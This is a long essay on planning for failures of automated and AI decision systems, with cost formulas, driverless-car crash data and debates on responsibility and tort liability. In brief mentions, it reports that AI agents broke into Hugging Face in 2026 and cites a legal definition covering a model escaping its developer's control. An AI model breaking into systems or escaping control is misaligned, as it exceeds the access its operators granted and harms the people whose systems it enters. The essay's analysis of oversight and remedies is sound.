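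Perrow classed single-purpose agencies such as the post office as simple and loosely coupled. A benefits office run by clerks would also fit that class, because a clerk can set a doubtful file aside for a week. Automation can tighten the coupling. If a mistaken refusal automatically ends the claimant's housing subsidy and starts debt recovery that night, three agencies may have acted on the error before she opens the letter. An operator can easily loosen the coupling by making the other agencies wait ten days before acting on a refusal.

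Researchers at Berkeley who studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control disagreed with Perrow's pessimism. They found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. These organisations trained constantly and expected failures, and on the carriers even a junior sailor on deck could suspend flying. Their success supports planning for failure, whether or not it undermines Perrow's theory.

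Many operators plan to have a person take over when the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this often works less well than expected. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and handle whatever it cannot do. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills that they don't use. The person who takes over therefore has less practice than past workers did, and faces an unusually difficult situation. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant often manage well because they used to run it by hand. Their successors will not have that experience, so a fallback that works in the first year may fail later.

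### The parts of a failure plan

A plan has to begin with detection. Suppose officials at the benefits agency recheck 200 random claims each working day. They would normally find about one error a day, or about eleven with the 5% fault. An alarm set at five errors would go off by mistake about once a year and would catch the fault on its first day more than 98% of the time. It would miss smaller faults, since one that hit 0.05% of claims would wrong 1,000 people a year but add only one error to the sample every ten days. The check is also useless if officials rely on the same mistaken payroll match as the system. Someone also has to read the alarm. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

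Whoever sees the alarm then needs the authority to halt the system or a way to reach someone who has it. According to the SEC, senior staff at Knight saw huge positions building up when the market opened, but the firm had no procedure for halting the server's orders. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Elsewhere, staff may hesitate to halt a system because a needless halt would be embarrassing or would make their department miss a target. If the plan sets in advance how many errors trigger a halt, staff don't have to make that decision themselves.

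Halting the system is only useful if the fallback works. The agency receives about 167,000 claims a month. If each takes half an hour and an official has 140 working hours a month, the agency would need about 600 trained officials to replace the system. Few agencies would keep so many in reserve. In this example, every error is a refusal, so the system could go on granting claims while officials decided the ones it would have refused. With the fault present, that would take about 150 officials. The usual mistake is to count employees who have never decided a claim as reserves. Another is to fall back on an older program that uses the same faulty data.

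Next, the agency needs records of which version of the system decided each claim and what data it used, so that it can search for everyone the fault affected. Even an operator that wants to keep these records can lose them, for instance if the software company deletes its logs after thirty days and the fault lasts for sixty.

Notice should then go to everyone affected, including the many who never complained because they assumed the refusal was correct. Some letters will go to old addresses, since people who lost their income may have lost their homes too. A badly written letter may invite recipients to "reapply", which makes them start again and may lose them their claim to payment for the months they have already missed.

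To reverse the errors, the agency should decide the affected claims again without waiting for each person to appeal. Rerunning them through a hurriedly corrected program may replace one set of errors with another, so officials should check a sample before any decisions go out. They also have to tell anyone who acted on an original refusal, such as a debt collector, that it has been reversed, because correcting the benefit file does not by itself stop collection.

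The agency must also set money aside for compensation. A reserve based on ordinary errors will be too small, because those arrive a few at a time, while a systematic fault produces thousands of claims at once. For a company, the fault may also use up the money meant to pay those claims. Knight's loss left it with what the SEC calls "net capital problems".

Rehearsal shows whether the rest of the plan works. The agency could switch off automatic refusals for a day each quarter, without warning most of the staff, and have officials decide the claims. It could also plant a known error in test data and measure how long it takes staff to find it. Organisations tend to rehearse the halt, which is quick and dramatic, and neglect the letters and payments.

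### When a plan is worth its cost

A plan is worth having if it costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent. If c is its yearly cost, p the chance of a serious fault in a year, and L the loss from such a fault, it pays when

p × (L without the plan − L with the plan) > c

Suppose that each wrong refusal causes $500 of harm beyond the unpaid benefit. Without a plan, the agency takes two years to find the 5% fault, which by then has wrongly refused 200,000 people and done $100 million of harm. With a plan, it finds the fault within a month, and the harm is about $4.2 million. Daily checks cost $1 million a year, training 150 reserve officials costs $500,000, and records and rehearsals cost another $500,000, so c is $2 million. If the chance of such a fault is 5% a year, the plan prevents an expected $4.8 million of harm a year, more than twice its cost.

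The weak point is p, because nobody can measure the chance of a fault that has not yet appeared. But the agency can calculate that the plan would waste money only if p were below about 2.1% a year, or one such fault in 48 years. By the 3/n rule, it would need more than 140 years of fault-free operation, under unchanged conditions, to show that p is that low. So even an operator that thinks its system is excellent may have no evidence that would justify going without a plan.

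The formula does not always justify an elaborate plan. A library system that decides 2,000 small fines a year might, with a similar fault, overcharge 200 people by $20 each in two years. A 5% chance of losing $4,000 is an expected loss of $200 a year. That amount would pay for a telephone number and a refund form but not for reserve staff. The formula gives too low a figure if L includes only what the operator expects to pay, because most of the harm falls on claimants. It helps little when the harm is a death, which no reserve fund can put right.

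### What regulators already require

Aviation has planned for failure for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular on the safety of aircraft systems, told designers to assume that any single part could fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the aircraft could still fly and land safely. It also told them to assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combination was extremely improbable. Its replacement, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), refers to the same requirement about single failures. It also emphasises, on Congress's instruction, that manufacturers should clearly document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The circular is guidance, so manufacturers may satisfy the underlying regulation in other ways.

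British nuclear regulators took a similar approach to software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Plants that needed more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms. If a simple mechanical shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the software, both will fail together only once in ten million. No feasible test of the software alone could support that figure, but the calculation depends on the two failures being independent.

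Financial regulation goes further into how a firm is run. The SEC fined Knight under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders before they reach the market. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. This makes it harder for a firm to keep a plan that exists only on paper, because a named person has vouched for it.

AI-specific rules focus on reporting incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 days to report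 a death. The OMB memorandum for American federal agencies comes closer to a failure plan because it calls for a fail-safe where practicable, in addition to monitoring and appeals.

Reporting helps regulators spot patterns and warn other operators. It would do little for the woman whose benefits claim the system refused. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, so 200,000 wrongly refused claims would not count. Neither the Californian act nor the European code requires operators to keep trained staff in reserve or write to the people harmed.

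### Plans as excuses, and fallbacks that decay

The risk that a plan will make an agency less careful is a weak argument against having one. Critics worry that an agency with a hotline and a compensation fund may feel free to release a system it has barely tested, much as some insured drivers take less care. But in the example above, carelessness would have to raise the yearly chance of the fault from 5% to over 70% before the plan did more harm than good.

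It is a better argument against treating a plan as permission to use a system. The formula compares a system that has a plan with the same system without one, so it can't show whether the agency should use the system at all. If the clerks were doing well and the machine is worse, a good plan only limits the damage from a bad decision. Aviation rules require both reliable parts and an aircraft that can survive their failure, so a manufacturer cannot make up for an unreliable part by showing that the aircraft would survive without it.

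The other objection is that fallbacks decay. Bainbridge's argument implies that the better a system works, the less practice its human replacements get. Managers looking for savings also have an obvious reason to cut reserve staff who have had nothing to do for five years. If the agency's plan worked only half the time, it would prevent an expected $2.4 million of harm a year, barely more than the $2 million it costs. Regular rehearsal slows the decay, and so does giving officials a share of real claims to decide every week.

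Some systems will be left with no fallback, because the work has become too fast or too large for people to resume. The operator will still be able to switch such a system off, but won't do so if, for example, that would stop all benefit payments. An operator that foresees this should count it as a disadvantage of automating before it dismisses the last people who know how to do the work.

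## The case for assuming that the systems work well

Reserve staff, rehearsals and appeals cost money, and an agency may need months to set them up. Objectors think that much of this effort is wasted on a good system. People already rely on machines all day without asking for proof, they argue, and delay does harm if a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. They also argue that if the system's decisions are correct, a procedure for challenging them can only cost money or turn right answers into wrong ones.

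### Trust as a working default

It seems more sensible to accept a machine's output until somebody has a specific reason to doubt it than to demand proof of every result. Shoppers don't ask for proof that a till has added up their bill correctly, and airline passengers don't ask to see the autopilot's test results. English courts have taken much the same approach to evidence from computers. A society that demanded proof every time would have to give up most of its machines. The benefits agency might need as many officials to confirm every decision as it would to replace the system.

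Trusting tills by default is reasonable because people have several ways of catching a bad one. Customers can add up the bill themselves, and a shop that overcharged everyone would soon hear about it. Trust by default is much less reasonable where errors stay hidden. If a system refuses a woman's benefit claim, she can't see the payroll record behind the refusal, and she doesn't know the other people it has wrongly refused.

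Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that people extend this trust to AI systems before anyone has shown that they work. They find the habit even among auditors, who check whether a hiring tool is biased but rarely ask whether it can pick good employees. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly done harm. They sorted the failures into four classes:

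- Impossible tasks, which no system could do with the data available. Software cannot read criminality from a face, and police records cannot show where all crime happens, because many victims never report it.
- Engineering failures in the design, the construction or the safeguards. Idaho based its formula for disability support on data so poor that the team had to throw out two-thirds of the records.
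- Failures after deployment, when conditions or users differ from what the designers expected. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
- Communication failures, when sellers claim too much or explain too little. Amazon said that police should set its face-matching software to 95% or 99% confidence, but it had promoted the product with settings of 80% or 85%.

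Raji and colleagues class the lack of a working appeals process as an engineering failure, alongside a carbon monoxide alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave of the hand. On this view, an agency that launches a benefits system without appeals has launched an unfinished product. Idaho had officials to review appeals, but they felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the formula's result.

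A collection of failures cannot show how common failure is, because it leaves out the systems that worked. The 283 cases in Raji and colleagues' paper undermine a general presumption that AI works, but they are no argument against a particular system with a good record in the same job. The cases also end in 2021, and systems have improved a great deal since then. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, still relied on the paper in 2025 when it wrote that AI systems often "fail profoundly at even basic tasks".

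The institute's newer examples are more useful. Doctors use an OpenAI transcription tool called Whisper, which often invents whole passages when nobody is speaking. The institute cites researchers who expect generative models to keep inventing things even if their training data contain no errors. This evidence establishes that the fault exists, but not whether a doctor's own hurried notes would be worse. The institute also accepts that image-classifying software has improved cancer screening, so "AI" is too broad a category to presume either that it works well or that it doesn't.

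AI agents present a further difficulty because they carry out long tasks in many steps, so even a low error rate per step can produce many failed tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent. To complete 99% of such tasks without a mistake, it could make only about one error in 5,000 steps. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes will do better. But highly skilled agents can still be unreliable, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could do so only because they were highly skilled.

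### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

The comparative argument is strongest where human error kills people. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator, told a symposium in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, he asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect self-driving cars. If machines had done all the driving and caused 10% fewer deaths, about 3,500 of those people would have lived.

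In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that they modelled how the cars might arrive, spread and improve, and compared 500 scenarios. One policy allowed the cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while stricter policies held them back until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to the results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in every combination that Kalra and Groves tried. In some cases the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

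Deploying autonomous cars early saves some lives at once, and developers can improve the cars faster once they are on the road. But the model could not show that any real car was 10% safer, and the case for an early start weakens if a bad crash turns the public against the technology. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that were enough to shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

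Real crash figures are now available, mostly from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Teoh and colleagues, supported by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, began with the crash reports that federal rules have required since 2021. Companies had to report even scratches that a human driver would ignore, so they read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample possibly met that standard. They then compared Waymo's crashes with police records for human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

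Waymo publishes its own comparison, using methods from peer-reviewed papers that its researchers co-wrote. It also studied liability claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in work that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. Swiss Re's figures for human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, according to Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream*.

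| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counts | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, to December 2024 | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% fewer (86% against newer cars) |
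| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% fewer (90% against newer cars) |

Teoh and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and Waymo describes the larger claims study as still under review. However, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Different methods give similar results, so it is hard to argue that Waymo's cars crash more often than the average driver in these places.

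The size of the advantage is less certain. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used only police-reported crashes, from an earlier period and a wider area that includes Oakland. They found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on very few miles.

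The figures are also weak evidence about deaths. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, an average driver covering Waymo's 50 million miles would have a one in three chance of being in no fatal crash. Waymo's lack of fatal crashes therefore does little to show that its rate is lower. The company accepts that even its present mileage is too small for a statistical test of deaths.

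The results also do not automatically carry over to other companies or roads. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data for a comparison, and a company with a bad record has little reason to volunteer its own. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The insurers' trade association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before insurers price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

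The average driver is the right standard for estimating the harm caused by delay. Some critics would object that this standard is too low, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, but the cars would replace those drivers too. Deciding whether a company has made its cars as safe as it reasonably could requires a different standard. Teoh and colleagues similarly warn that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

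### What a better average leaves out

Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state road safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants people to judge the cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. He is right about how to decide whether to allow the cars, but anyone hurt in the crash in the video still has medical bills.

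Waymo's rates imply that its cars were in about 180 injury crashes over those 271 million miles, whoever was at fault. Average human drivers would have been in about 840 more. Preventing those injuries does not compensate the people who were hurt, just as a surgeon with the best record in her hospital must still answer for leaving a swab inside a patient. A lower error rate is a good reason to use a machine, but not a reason for its operator to refuse a remedy. Using the machine and providing a remedy conflict only if the remedy would delay the machine's deployment or make it too expensive to run.

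A fair comparison also has to count the errors that remain after people have had a chance to correct them. Suppose clerks make h errors a year and appeals correct a share r of them, while a machine makes m errors and allows no appeals. The machine leaves fewer people wronged only if

m < h × (1 − r)

If clerks make 20,000 errors and a machine makes 10,000, none of which are corrected, the machine leaves fewer people wronged only if appeals correct fewer than half of the clerks' errors. If appeals correct 60% of them, the clerks leave 8,000 people wronged and the machine leaves 10,000, even though the machine makes half as many errors.

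An average can also improve while some people become worse off. Suppose 100,000 of the benefits agency's 2 million claimants have very common names. Clerks get 1% of all claims wrong, including 1,000 from this group. The system makes half as many errors overall, but it confuses people who share a name, so 3,000 of its 10,000 errors affect this group, tripling their risk. Someone who didn't know her own name would choose the system, but people who know they are in this group could reasonably ask why they should face a higher risk so that everyone else can face a lower one.

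Operators can test for this if they have enough data. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', but that figure was based on only three crashes. This worrying result largely disappeared in Waymo's own analysis of far more miles, which found nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with about 65 expected from human drivers.

Driverless cars already operate under rules for attribution and remedy, so they are a poor example of machines doing well without them. Companies must report crashes, the cars' operators are publicly known, and injured people can make insurance claims. Researchers could compare the cars with human drivers only because these arrangements existed. The arrangements also need enforcement. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal consent order against Cruise, which had failed to report fully on the crash in which its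 car dragged a pedestrian.

Aviation gives a similar reason to doubt trust by default. Passengers board without asking for proof of safety partly because investigators have spent decades finding out why earlier aircraft crashed. Raji and colleagues recommend the National Transportation Safety Board, the American body that does this work, as a model for AI. When the board investigated fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars, it blamed missing safeguards, such as an alert for drivers who take their hands off the wheel, as well as the failure to detect a pedestrian or a truck. In 2026 it opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, although the injuries were minor.

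If machines become reliable partly because people trace their failures, an operator that stops tracing them because its machine is reliable may lose that reliability. Better engines and navigation also made flying safer, so it is hard to say how much crash investigators contributed. The aviation example also supports attribution more than remedy, because learning from a crash requires only attribution.

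### If the decisions really are right

The objectors' most ambitious argument assumes that the benefits system decides well. If it does, nearly everyone who complains is asking for money they have no right to. Reviews cost money, and a reviewer will sometimes grant the claim of a sympathetic person who does not qualify. As the system improves, a larger share of reversals will be mistakes.

This argument is sound as far as it goes, and a formula can show how far that is. Let π be the share of complaints that are justified. Let s be the share of justified complaints that reviewers uphold, and f the share of unjustified ones that they uphold by mistake. If a wrong refusal costs H, a wrong payment costs G and a review costs c, reviews do more good than harm when

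π·s·H > (1 − π)·f·G + c

In the earlier example, 40,000 people complained and 4,000 of them were entitled to the money, so π is 10%. Suppose reviewers uphold 90% of the justified complaints and 5% of the unjustified ones. They correct 3,600 wrong refusals and make 1,800 wrong payments. If a wrong refusal costs the claimant $4,500, a wrong payment costs the public $4,000 and a review costs $50, the average review saves claimants $405 and costs $230, including wrong payments. The agency's reviews produce a net benefit of about $7 million a year.

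With these figures, reviews do more harm than good once fewer than about 6% of complaints are justified, which might well happen with a very accurate system. The agency could then abolish the reviews or improve them. If reviewers asked for specific evidence, such as proof that a payroll record belonged to someone else, they might uphold only 1% of unjustified complaints while still catching most of the justified ones. Reviews would then do more good than harm as long as at least about 2% of complaints were justified.

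The argument's weakness is that nobody knows π in advance. An official who wants to end reviews because hardly any complaints are justified can support that claim only by reviewing some of the complaints, ideally a random sample. The formula also undervalues reviews because it treats each complaint separately, even though one justified complaint can expose a systematic fault.

It can be hard to establish that a system decides well, as in a British case that Raji and colleagues describe. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests taken by foreign students. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. At those rates, between about 340 and about 10,000 of the roughly 34,000 invalid results would be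 false accusations.

Of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of them did so by showing that they had not cheated. Some of the others may have cheated and won on different grounds, as the objectors' argument implies, and some of those who lost may have been innocent. Neither side can therefore use the number of successful appeals to work out how often the system was wrong.

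Accuracy also doesn't determine what a system should aim for. Two benefits systems might each decide 99.5% of claims correctly, but one wrongly refuses 10,000 people and the other wrongly pays 10,000. Raji and colleagues call such design choices normative, and they criticise the visa scheme for putting far more effort into finding cheats than into protecting people it falsely accused. A claimant may accept every fact about her case and still think the system should give people more benefit of the doubt.

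Such a complaint often belongs with the legislature, like a complaint about the income limit. But the legislature may have left the choice to the agency, and the agency may have accepted whatever setting the software company supplied. In that case, nobody with the authority to make the choice has made it. The refusals are then "correct" only in the sense that they match the company's setting, and officials may not have to defend that setting until individuals complain.

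### How long to wait for a remedy

The objectors' best remaining point is that waiting for an appeals office would delay the system's benefits. Suppose the agency's clerks currently hear no appeals. The agency could start the new system at once without appeals, or keep the clerks until it has built an appeals office. The system would prevent 10,000 wrong refusals a year, worth $4,500 each, or $45 million in total, so each month of waiting would cost $3.75 million. Once the office opened, its reviews would be worth $7 million a year.

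Appeals would make up for a one-month wait after a little more than six months, but for a one-year wait only after more than six years, and by then the agency might have replaced the system. If the agency expects to replace it five years from now, the longest wait worth accepting is about eight months.

The comparative argument therefore defeats a strict deployment condition in some cases, which must meet three requirements. The machine must leave fewer people wronged than the present arrangement does, after counting the errors that appeals correct. The evidence for this must come from the same kind of use. The remedy must also take so long to build that waiting for it would do more harm than it could later prevent. For example, it would be hard to defend a government that kept a much safer car off the road for years while it perfected a compensation scheme.

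Usually, though, an operator can do both. The agency could start the system now and open the appeals office six months later, if it keeps full records from the first day so that reviewers can reopen the early refusals. But the office may never open, because the agency saves money without it and most people who are wrongly refused don't know that the decision was wrong. A legislature could reduce that risk by making the agency's permission to run the system expire on a fixed date unless appeals are working.

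## The case that someone is already answerable

If an agency wrongly refuses a benefit claim and hears no appeals, the claimant may still be able to sue the agency or the company that built its system. Some philosophers and lawyers think this makes the deployment condition unnecessary. They argue that people design, sell and switch on every machine, and that those people are already morally and legally responsible for what it does.

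### Blame for the decision to use a machine

Matthias and Sparrow argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap because nobody controls what such a machine does at the moment it causes harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, responds with the case of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car by then, but he is still responsible because he knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car, since both know what kinds of accident can happen even though they can't predict a particular one.

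The epilepsy example is persuasive because most readers assume the driver took a bad risk. Suppose his doctor had told him that, after years of treatment, he was no more likely to have a seizure than anyone else. Few people would then blame him, even though he knew a seizure was possible. A person must therefore take an unreasonable risk, not just a known one, to be blamed. If a car crashes half as often as its owner would, letting it drive is the careful choice. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, but it does not address foreseeable harm from a reasonable choice.

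In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that some harms are blameless, so nothing is missing when nobody gets the blame. Where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who made or allowed a machine that was too dangerous. For them the real problem is a "control gap", where a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk acceptable. Their account of blame is convincing, but somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable and who pays for a blameless accident.

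Peter Königs (2022) asks people who worry about responsibility gaps to say when the gaps occur and why they are bad. Both requests are fair, since it is implausible that a gap opens whenever a machine learns. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a gap, partly because responsibility takes several forms. Where blame doesn't fit, people may still be able to demand an explanation or a repair. Supporters of the deployment condition can accept all of this, since the condition does not depend on blame.

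Someone may also be responsible without anybody being able to identify them. The 2025 chapter compares this to stepping in chewing gum after whoever dropped it has walked away. It illustrates the problem of many hands with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Most victims will face this problem of identifying who is responsible, and philosophers who deny the gap do not claim to have solved it.

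### Choosing in advance who will answer

Johnson (2014) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap would arise only if people chose to release a machine that nobody understands or controls, and separately chose to accept that nobody will answer for it. Engineers answer for bridges because laws, professional codes and public expectations require them to, and nothing about a neural network prevents people from requiring the same of its makers.

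Johnson's argument refutes the idea that technology makes a responsibility gap inevitable, but it doesn't show that people will avoid one. She warns that some of those involved in developing a technology could persuade everyone else to accept machines without responsible owners. If responsibility depends on arrangements that people make, they have good reason to make those arrangements before the machine starts work, so her argument supports the deployment condition more than it undermines it.

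One such arrangement is for someone to accept responsibility beforehand. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person should agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to the deaths. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* similarly recommends that a hospital not be allowed to use an AI system until a document names who is responsible for developing it, checking it locally, monitoring it, reviewing incidents and suspending its use.

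This works well for explaining and paying, which people can take on by agreement, as a guarantor does for a friend's loan. It works less well for blame, because a guarantor who repays the loan has done nothing wrong, and signing a form does not make an officer deserve punishment for a massacre. The wrong person may also sign. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that making psychiatrists fully liable for the AI they use would let developers and institutions pass on the risks of opaque systems that they control. A signature helps a victim most if the signer can stop the system and has the money to pay.

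### Gaps that people might welcome

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are good. Some decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, involve a serious moral loss whatever anyone chooses. A doctor who has to choose may feel guilty for years, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare her that.

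This would be valuable, but only where the choice is truly tragic. If the hospital is short of ventilators because its managers ignored warnings, a machine that relieves the doctor of guilt may also draw attention away from the managers. Deciding a benefit claim is not a tragic choice, because the rules give a right answer and a wrong refusal is a mistake. Even when the choice is tragic, somebody chose the rule the machine uses to pick a patient, and the family of the patient who was not picked can reasonably ask that person to defend it.

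*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a gap might do little harm. A programmer can correct a fault even if there is nobody to punish, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier even if nobody is to blame for his death. Both points are true, but the programmer has to learn of the fault, someone has to pay for the repair, and the soldier's family won't learn from the funeral how he died.

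### Three claims over one burst pipe

The legal version of the argument is more practical, because a court can often order a defendant to pay without deciding who deserves moral blame. In an invented example, a landlord uses an AI agent, built by a software company, to run the heating in a block of flats and answer tenants' messages. The landlord tells it to cut energy bills. One freezing weekend, the agent mistakes an occupied flat for a vacant one and turns off the heating. A pipe bursts and ruins $6,000 of the tenant's belongings. When she complains, the agent tells her to move to a hotel and promises that the landlord will refund the $900 bill. The landlord refuses to pay for the belongings or the hotel.

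| Claim | Defendant | What the tenant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Landlord or software company | The defendant owed her a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and thereby caused her loss |
| Product liability | Software company | The software counts as a product, it was defective and the defect caused her loss |
| Agency | Landlord | The landlord led her reasonably to believe that the agent could promise a refund, and she relied on the promise |

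In a negligence claim, it is easier to show that the software company had a duty of care than to prove that it broke that duty. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, as Lawfare explains. But Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* says that developers are liable only if they left out a well-established precaution that the claimant can prove would have prevented the harm. The tenant might argue that the software should have had a minimum temperature that the agent could not override, and would need evidence that such limits are common in heating software. Another Lawfare article notes that following industry standards is no defence if the whole industry takes too little care, although developers need not adopt cutting-edge research.

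A tenant who sues in product liability does not have to prove carelessness. But American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which largely ruled out strict liability, according to *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026). Courts have begun to move away from this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court allowed several claims to proceed, partly on allegations about the product's design. The court did not rule on whether the allegations were true, as Mondaq notes. A tenant who alleges a bad design may also have to show that a safer one was practical, which is much of what she would have to prove in negligence.

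The agency claim is the simplest. American statutes on electronic contracts already recognise agreements that software makes without human review. The landlord put the agent in charge of tenants' messages, and someone in that position could promise a hotel refund. If the agent had promised ten years' free rent, the tenant could not reasonably have believed it.

Agency law might also help her recover the $6,000, but this is less clear. If a caretaker employed by the landlord had carelessly turned off the heating, the landlord would have to pay, even if it had chosen and trained him well. Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to AI agents because, they argue, whoever delegates broad discretion bears the risk of how an agent uses it. Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that current law does not work this way, because an AI system has no legal duties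 and so cannot commit the wrong for which an employer would answer.

Weil's account seems the better description of tort law today, and it undermines the claim that existing law is enough. On his account, when a caretaker ran the heating, the tenant had to prove only that the caretaker was careless. Once a machine replaces the caretaker, she has to prove that the landlord or the software company was careless. She then has less of a remedy than before, which breaches even the moderate version of the deployment condition.

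The woman who was refused benefits also lost money without suffering any physical damage, and negligence law imposes only limited duties to prevent such losses. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts should allow claims for economic or emotional injury when an AI model's behavior closely resembles a serious wrong committed by a person. Even if courts agreed, confusing two people with the same name might not be serious enough.

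### Blaming the machine

Defendants have tried to avoid liability by treating the machine as a separate actor. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, and the chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. This was a simple case of misleading a customer, and the ruling does not bind American courts.

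Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* cites a 1979 IBM training manual, which stated that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. That is close to the strictest form of the deployment condition. AB 316 starts from the same premise but allows computers to make decisions.

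AB 316 would bar the tenant's landlord from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it leaves the rest of the case unchanged. It doesn't create strict liability, so the tenant would still have to prove her case. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault was theirs.

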